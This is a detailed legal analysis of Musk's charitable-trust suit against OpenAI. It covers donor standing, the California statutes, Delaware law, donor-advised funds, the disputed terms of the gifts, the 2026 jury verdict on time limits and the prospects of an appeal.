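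The California Court of Appeal's decision in *Wiltgen v. Superior Court* (2014) is evidence against the prediction. In that case, apparently a dispute about a school booster club, the judges said that allowing fiduciaries and identifiable beneficiaries to sue was "a far cry from allowing any disgruntled donor to pursue personal litigation". However, the opinion is unpublished, so California's rules generally forbid citing it. It also concerned donors who wanted damages for themselves, and the judges expressly left open claims that false promises had induced a gift.

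The "modern trend" that Gonzalez Rogers invoked comes partly from legislation. Kansas, Iowa and North Carolina have passed statutes that let donors sue, according to *Protecting Donor Intent*, a survey by Philanthropy Roundtable, which campaigns for donors' rights. OpenAI quoted a 2005 article by the legal scholar Iris Goodwin, who found that nearly all modern American authorities denied standing to a donor who had not expressly kept a reversion. The article predates the Third Restatement's rule by seven years, so it provides little evidence about the trend since.

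The current California Supreme Court might well let the donor of a restricted gift sue, but the question is open, and the court would first have to overrule or distinguish *O'Hara*. Gonzalez Rogers treated the question as settled, writing that OpenAI's argument "collapses upon a quick review of California case law".

### Special interest as a separate ground

Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk would have standing "in any event" through a special interest. This ground could sustain the ruling if a higher court rejected settlor standing, but only if the two were separate. Her first reason for it was the Third Restatement's comment that every settlor has a special interest, which amounts to settlor standing. Under the older rule, Musk needed some stake beyond having created the trust.

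The judge relied on Musk's right to advise. The Restatement comment she quoted covers a settlor to whom the trust gives an express power to control or advise the trustee. Lowell Patton had such a power. For Musk, she cited documents from his donor-advised funds, which are poor evidence that he had the power to tell OpenAI how to spend the money. When Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, he agreed to "continue to donate and advise", but an offer of advice is not an express power over a trustee, and she did not rely on it here.

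Her remaining reason was that Musk had argued, "with some factual support", that he attached conditions to his gifts. This is the most persuasive of the three reasons, because when a charity drops a particular purpose, a donor who gave for that purpose loses something that the general public does not. It also fits Traynor's remark about donors. But the conditions were in dispute, and without them there might be no trust to enforce, so on this reasoning Musk's special interest depended on the same evidence as the trust.

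### The statutes

Section 5142(a) of the Corporations Code lists who may sue over a breach of charitable trust by a charitable corporation:

- the corporation, or a member suing in its name
- an officer
- a director
- a person with a reversionary, contractual or property interest in the trust's assets
- the attorney general, or a relator

Musk could qualify only under the fourth category. OpenAI argued that he did not, because he had disclaimed any reversion, given up ownership of the money, and dropped his contract claim eight days before the motion. Gonzalez Rogers found in footnote 10 that he qualified anyway, "given his special interest and arguable quasi-contractual interest".

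Neither of those is on the list. Special interest is a common-law category. A quasi-contract is an obligation to repay that a court imposes because it would be unjust for someone to keep a benefit. It doesn't require an agreement, so it is not a contract. Musk's surviving claim for unjust enrichment was a quasi-contract claim.

The most likely explanation is in another part of the order, where Gonzalez Rogers described the unjust enrichment claim as resting on an alleged "implied agreement" that OpenAI had not honoured. She seems to have thought that Musk had given up one legal claim but could still rely on the agreement behind it. OpenAI maintained that he had abandoned the allegation that a contract existed. Even if she was right that he could still rely on the agreement, the statute requires an interest in the trust's assets, and someone whom OpenAI owes a refund has a claim against OpenAI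 instead. The word "arguable" adds little support, because although a dispute about facts can go to a jury, whether a quasi-contract counts as "contractual" is a question of law for the judge.

The finding became more awkward in April 2026, when Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, cited section 5142(a) as authority for the orders he wanted against OpenAI and promised not to seek any remedy that would benefit him personally. A quasi-contractual interest is an interest in getting one's own money back, which Musk had now promised not to seek.

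Invoking section 5142 also carried a risk for Musk. The legislature passed it after *Holt*, and the Probate Code adopts the common law only where no statute has modified it. A court could read the section's list of who may sue as complete, and then an ordinary settlor could not sue a charitable corporation, whatever the Third Restatement provides. OpenAI did not make this argument in its motion, and it would have fitted badly with OpenAI's main position that the section does not cover Delaware corporations like itself.

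Section 17510.8 of the Business and Professions Code, which requires a charity to use contributions for the purposes it declared when seeking them, played a smaller part. OpenAI argued that the section only restates existing trust law and that courts leave its enforcement to the attorney general. It also argued that the section covers appeals to the public, not requests to a charity's own members. Musk was a member until February 2018, and OpenAI said it had not asked him for money after that. Gonzalez Rogers did not rule on the section because she had found standing on other grounds.

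### Delaware

Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a corporation is incorporated governs how it is run internally, so a company operating in many states follows one set of rules about its directors. OpenAI, a Delaware corporation, argued that section 5142 of California's code therefore did not apply to it. It also relied on the statute's wording. That part of the code defines "corporation" as a nonprofit organised under California law, with exceptions that OpenAI said did not apply, and the code names foreign corporations in the provisions that cover them. OpenAI said that no court had ever applied section 5142 to a corporation from another state.

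Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument in footnote 10. She wrote that the doctrine gives way where another state has "a more significant relationship" to the parties and the transaction, and that states may apply their own law to a corporation's contracts, wrongs and transfers of property. OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California, had its main office and activities there, and had allegedly breached the trust in the state. She cited *State Farm v. Superior Court* (2003) for the rule that California may apply its own law to an out-of-state corporation with enough contacts in California. OpenAI had cited the same case for the opposite conclusion.

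This reasonably addresses the constitutional and practical concerns behind the doctrine, because a donor's claim that a charity misused a gift is about property, which is less internal than a dispute over board elections. But it does not resolve the question of the statute's wording. Even if California law governs the dispute, a court could still find that section 5142, by its own definitions, covers only California corporations. If section 5142 does not cover OpenAI, Musk's standing rests on the common law alone.

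OpenAI invoked the doctrine to exclude a California statute but never showed that Delaware law would bar a donor from suing. The only Delaware authority it cited on charitable gifts was *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in which the Delaware Supreme Court decided a suit by the state's attorney general over a family foundation. OpenAI cited the case for the principle that the founder of a charitable corporation gives it money outright, to use for any of its purposes within the limits of its certificate and bylaws. That principle helps OpenAI on whether Musk created a trust, because a founder whose gift carries no terms of its own has nothing separate to enforce. It does not settle what happens when a donor does attach terms. OpenAI cited no Delaware decision on whether such a donor may sue or must leave the matter to the attorney general, and Gonzalez Rogers did not look for one because she had chosen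 California law.

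## Whose gifts they were and what terms they carried: from the January 2026 ruling to the appeal

Even if California lets donors sue, Musk had to show that he was the donor. His money had reached OpenAI through YC.org and through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity, and OpenAI argued that these organisations had made the gifts. It also argued that the gifts carried no terms of their own, so there was no trust to enforce. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument about intermediaries in January 2026 and left the dispute about terms for trial, but the jury never reached it.

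### The donor-advised funds and YC.org

OpenAI's first argument relied on tax law. Donors to a donor-advised fund can deduct their gifts only because they give up control of the money and keep no more than what the tax code calls "advisory privileges". OpenAI said that donors to a fiscal sponsor like YC.org give up control in the same way, so Musk had parted with any interest in the money before OpenAI received it. It argued that he had therefore suffered no Article III injury and that the settlors of any trust were Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org.

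On Article III standing, OpenAI relied mainly on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, decided in 2022. Philip Pinkert had an account at Schwab's donor-advised fund and sued over fees he considered excessive. He accepted that Schwab owned the money but said he had kept the right to choose investments and recipients, and that the fees left him with less to direct. The trial court dismissed the case because he had given up title and control in exchange for a tax deduction. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on the narrower ground that Pinkert had never reserved a right to advise on the money that paid the fees, so Schwab had taken no advisory right from him. It did not decide what kind of right a donor has to advise a fund.

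The trial court's reasoning in *Pinkert* would defeat Musk too, but the Ninth Circuit's might not. Gonzalez Rogers held in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* that OpenAI had extended *Pinkert* too far. Pinkert had sued his own fund over a side issue, she wrote, while Musk was suing the charity that ended up with the money for breaking the terms of the gift. That difference is real but doesn't clearly help Musk, and OpenAI thought it made his position worse because he was a step further from the money than Pinkert had been. According to OpenAI, no court had let a donor to a fund like Pinkert's, or to a fiscal sponsor, sue the eventual recipient for breach of charitable trust.

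She also noted that the trial court in *Pinkert* had distinguished *L.B.*, the UCLA case, because the donor in *L.B.* had made a restricted gift and Pinkert had not. That distinction helps Musk only if his gifts were restricted. His agreements with the intermediaries described his contributions as unconditional, so any restriction had to be added when the intermediaries paid OpenAI. OpenAI said that no intermediary had added one and that Musk had no power to make them do so.

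Her other reason was that Musk had kept a right to advise the funds and had used it to send money to OpenAI. A fund may ignore such advice, so whether this reason is enough depends on what the right is supposed to prove.

Musk's role in recommending the grants may well be enough for Article III standing, because a person can be injured without owning the property involved. If OpenAI persuaded Musk to recommend it with promises it later broke, he lost the chance to send the money to another charity. That loss is real even though Vanguard could in theory have refused his recommendation.

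It is much harder to see how a right to advise could make Musk the settlor. A settlor needs property to put into the trust, and Vanguard and Fidelity owned the money when the grants left the funds. Gonzalez Rogers did not answer this point. She discussed the intermediaries only under Article III, and in a separate footnote she called Musk the settlor because he had created the trust, which was what OpenAI denied.

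She could have looked past the formal ownership, because courts sometimes treat the person who supplied the money as the settlor even if someone else signed the trust document. But Musk's tax deductions depended on the sponsors having real control, so it would be awkward for him to argue that they were only a conduit. The argument is stronger for the gifts made through YC.org, because OpenAI told Musk to pay that way and YC.org assured him beforehand that it could pass the money on. *Pinkert* did not involve a fiscal sponsor, and she does not consider in the order whether that matters.

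Gonzalez Rogers also worried that a ruling for OpenAI would weaken enforcement of many charitable trusts. Suppose the hospital donor from the earlier example gives her $1 million through a donor-advised fund, which passes it on with a note that it is for medical research, and the hospital spends it on a car park. On OpenAI's view, only the fund could complain as donor, and a fund that makes grants for many people has little reason to sue over one of them. This is a fair concern, but a federal court cannot relax Article III because of it. A donor who wants to enforce the terms of a gift can also give directly and still take a deduction, as Musk could have done once OpenAI had its own tax exemption.

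### Terms that matched the charter

Under section 28 of the Third Restatement, Musk created a trust only if he gave for a specific purpose rather than for OpenAI's general purposes. OpenAI said the only restrictions Musk's lawyers could identify were commitments it had already made publicly, in its certificate of incorporation, its charter and similar documents. It cited *Derblom v. Archdiocese of Hartford*, a 2023 Connecticut decision in which the court explained that the only limit on a general gift is that the organisation must use it to further the duties in its charter or articles, a limit that applies to all charitable gifts. If repeating the charter were enough to create a trust, every donor who had read it could claim to be a settlor.

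OpenAI also relied on its tax filings and audited accounts, which reported no restricted gifts. Musk had access to them and did not object. But the tax definition of a restricted gift excludes terms that only match the charity's articles, so the filings are weak evidence of whether such a term can create a trust.

Musk testified before trial that he gave on the terms that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers found a genuine factual dispute about whether he had attached those terms to his gifts. She also held that a donor's terms may match the charity's existing mission. She used the Restatement's example of a gift to a hospital or university for medical research, which creates a trust even though such institutions already do medical research.

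The hospital example doesn't quite fit OpenAI. A gift to a hospital for medical research limits how it may use the money, because hospitals also treat patients, train doctors and put up buildings. OpenAI's whole purpose was AI research for the public benefit, so a gift for that purpose rules out almost nothing. A closer comparison is a gift to a medical research institute "for medical research".

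Musk had a better argument available. A charity can amend its charter, but it cannot normally change the terms of a gift it has already accepted. In April 2020 OpenAI replaced the open-source commitment in its original charter with a promise to seek to distribute the technology. A donor who had made open source a term of his gift in 2016 could argue that the old purpose still governed that money, even if the term only repeated the charter at the time. But he would need evidence that he meant to fix the purpose permanently, and was not simply giving to an organisation whose purpose he liked.

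Musk's lawyers also suggested that the rule about general gifts applies only to donors from the public, not to a charity's founders. Gonzalez Rogers called this argument "novel, and unsupported" but did not rule on it.

### What the witnesses said about terms

Musk dropped his fraud claims on 24 and 25 April 2026, just before the trial began, according to AI Law Wiki. This left claims against OpenAI for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and a claim against Microsoft for aiding the breach. The fraud claims had not required him to prove a trust, so without them his case depended much more on the terms of the gifts.

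He had also promised that month not to seek any remedy for himself. By the end of the trial he wanted as much as $134 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and an order undoing the 2025 restructuring, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). Sending the money to the nonprofit suits a charitable trust claim, because a donor who enforces a trust does so for the charity's benefit. It also meant that his own injury now concerned what had become of the purpose he gave for, rather than getting money back.

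On 30 April Musk acknowledged that no contract set the terms of his donations. Bloomberg's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) reports him saying that he had relied on his understanding of the founding mission and on the corporate charter. "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he told OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt. Under the January ruling this answer did not by itself defeat his standing, since a donor's terms could match the charter. But it was very close to OpenAI's argument that Musk had no terms beyond those that applied to every donor.

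The next witness was Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office. His evidence mattered because he was most likely to know what instructions had gone out with the money. Gonzalez Rogers had cited his pretrial testimony when she found that the funds carried out Musk's recommendations. At trial he was less helpful to Musk. According to a TechCrunch summary that Reece (2026) quoted on his blog, OpenAI's lawyers asked every witness, including Birchall, Zilis and Musk's former chief of staff Sam Teller, to describe specific restrictions on the donations, and none did.

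Courthouse News reports that Birchall never discussed the term sheet for OpenAI's for-profit company with Musk. He himself thought that "a for-profit asking for donations wasn't realistic". That shows he saw a tension between donations and profit, but not that he or Musk had told OpenAI about any condition. Swift (2026) reported that the judge later struck Birchall's separate testimony about Musk's bid for OpenAI because Birchall had no personal knowledge of it.

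Musk's best documents came from the defendants. In November 2017, after telling Musk that he wanted to keep the nonprofit structure, Brockman wrote in his private notes that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without Musk. In a 2018 email, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans, and could not imagine that they had funded an open project so that it could become a closed business. Both men evidently understood what Musk and the other donors expected. A donor's expectation is not a term of the gift, but a jury could have treated these documents as evidence of such a term.

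In September 2017, Musk threatened by email to stop funding OpenAI unless it stayed a nonprofit, and he received reassurances, but the quarterly $5 million payments had already ended. A donor cannot add terms to money that the charity already has, so those emails could at most cover the later rent payments. For his earlier gifts, Musk needed evidence of terms from 2015 to mid-2017, and he had little besides the founding emails and the certificate.

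It was also unclear what "remain a nonprofit" required. OpenAI, Inc. never stopped being one. Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer who testified for OpenAI, found that 92 of the 100 largest US charities had for-profit subsidiaries, according to Local News Matters. Musk testified that discussing a for-profit subsidiary had not violated the mission, but he complained that the subsidiary had taken over. His lawyer Steven Molo compared this to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. Musk therefore needed a term like "you may have a for-profit subsidiary, but it must go on serving the nonprofit", which would be sensible in a gift agreement, but nobody had written one.

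In her closing argument on 14 May, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy said Musk had come "nowhere close" to proving that his donations came with conditions. She also called him a witness "whom no document and no other witness corroborates". The second claim was overstated, given Brockman's notes, but she had a strong case on the terms of the donations.

### The verdict and the time limits

The nine jurors began deliberating on Monday 18 May. Gonzalez Rogers meanwhile started hearing evidence on remedies, and an hour into the testimony of Musk's damages expert, the clerk interrupted to announce a verdict. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jury took less than two hours and did not get past the first question on the form. It found that Musk had brought both claims against OpenAI too late, and found for Microsoft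 on the same ground. Because the jury was only advisory, the decision belonged to the judge. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, she accepted the verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims.

The charitable trust claim had a three-year time limit, while Gonzalez Rogers had applied a two-year limit to unjust enrichment in her January order. Under California's discovery rule, the period starts when the plaintiff discovers the wrong or has reason to discover it. Musk sued on 5 August 2024, so the trust claim was late if he knew or should have known of the breach before 5 August 2021.

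| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2017 | Musk begins to suspect that he is being "swindled", by his own later testimony |
| August 2018 | Altman sends him a term sheet for a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, and he does not reply |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces OpenAI LP, and Musk asks Altman to make clear that he has no financial interest in it |
| July 2019 | Microsoft agrees to invest $1 billion |
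| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment and says publicly that Microsoft has essentially captured OpenAI |
| 5 August 2021 | Cut-off for the charitable trust claim |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion |
| 5 August 2024 | Musk sues in federal court |

OpenAI relied on the events of 2017 to 2019. Musk said that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until the 2023 investment removed the limits on investors' profits. Some evidence supported him. Altman had told him in March 2019 that investors in the new company "should never expect a profit". Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told him how high the profit cap was, or that OpenAI had moved substantially all of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the company. Musk also testified that he had read only the heading of a summary of terms and not "the fine print". That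 probably didn't help him much, because the discovery rule also covers what a person had reason to find out.

Musk's claim that he sued in time was hard to reconcile with his account of the terms of his gifts. If the gifts required OpenAI to be open source, he had noticed the breach by September 2020, when he wrote that the exclusive licence of GPT-3 to Microsoft seemed like "the opposite of open". If they simply required OpenAI to stay a nonprofit, the breach would have dated from 2019. To be in time, he needed a subtler term that OpenAI did not break until 2023, and he had the least evidence for that kind of term.

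The lawyers disagreed about what the verdict meant. Savitt called it "substantive" and said the jury had found that Musk's stories were "not facts". Molo called the time limit a technical defence and said the jury had made no finding on breach. Molo was right about the lack of a finding, and the jury's answer on timing does not show whether it believed Musk about the terms of his gifts or thought there was a trust at all.

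The attorney general has much longer to act, because section 12596 of California's Government Code allows the state ten years from the time a claim arises to enforce a charitable trust. If OpenAI broke a trust when it launched the for-profit company in March 2019, Musk's time to sue ran out in 2022, but the state has until 2029. A relator would presumably get the longer period too. California's refusal to make Musk a relator may therefore have hurt him more than it seemed to in 2025.

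### The appeal

Musk announced after the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he said the outcome set "a precedent to loot charities" and would badly damage Americans' willingness to give. Molo also said he planned to appeal. Press coverage up to early December 2026 appears to contain no mention of a notice of appeal, a brief or a Ninth Circuit schedule.

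One possible reason is that the case had a second phase, which in January still included xAI's competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk. Under the federal rules, the losing side normally cannot appeal a decision on only some of the claims in a case unless the judge expressly makes it a final judgment. Without such an order, Musk might have to wait until the second phase is over to appeal.

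Gonzalez Rogers suggested that Musk would find it hard to win an appeal, according to Fortune (2026). Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long* quotes Shubha Ghosh, a law professor there, who said that appeals on time limits are very rare because "it's usually a clear rule". The rule is fairly clear here too, but the larger obstacle is that when Musk should have known of a breach is a question of fact. Appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's findings of fact, so he would have a better chance if he found a legal error, such as one in the jury instructions.

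OpenAI could raise standing again if the appeal goes ahead. Because Article III limits the power of the federal courts, the parties cannot waive its standing requirement. The Ninth Circuit would have to decide whether Musk had a real injury before it considered the time limit, which would mean considering the donor-advised funds and *Pinkert* even if OpenAI did not mention them. OpenAI might prefer to say little about standing, because if Musk had none under Article III, the court would have to set aside the judgment that his claims were late. He could then try again in a state court, where Article III does not apply, and OpenAI would have to argue the time limit a second time.

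OpenAI has more to gain from its argument that California law does not let a settlor sue. Because OpenAI won at trial, it may defend the judgment on other grounds it raised in the district court, and it raised this one in its motion for summary judgment. The US Supreme Court held in *Dupree v. Younger* (2023) that a purely legal argument rejected at summary judgment can still be raised on appeal after a trial. The Ninth Circuit could leave the argument undecided if it agreed that Musk sued too late. If it disagreed, it would have to either decide whether California law lets him sue or send the case back to Gonzalez Rogers, who has not yet found whether his gifts carried any terms.
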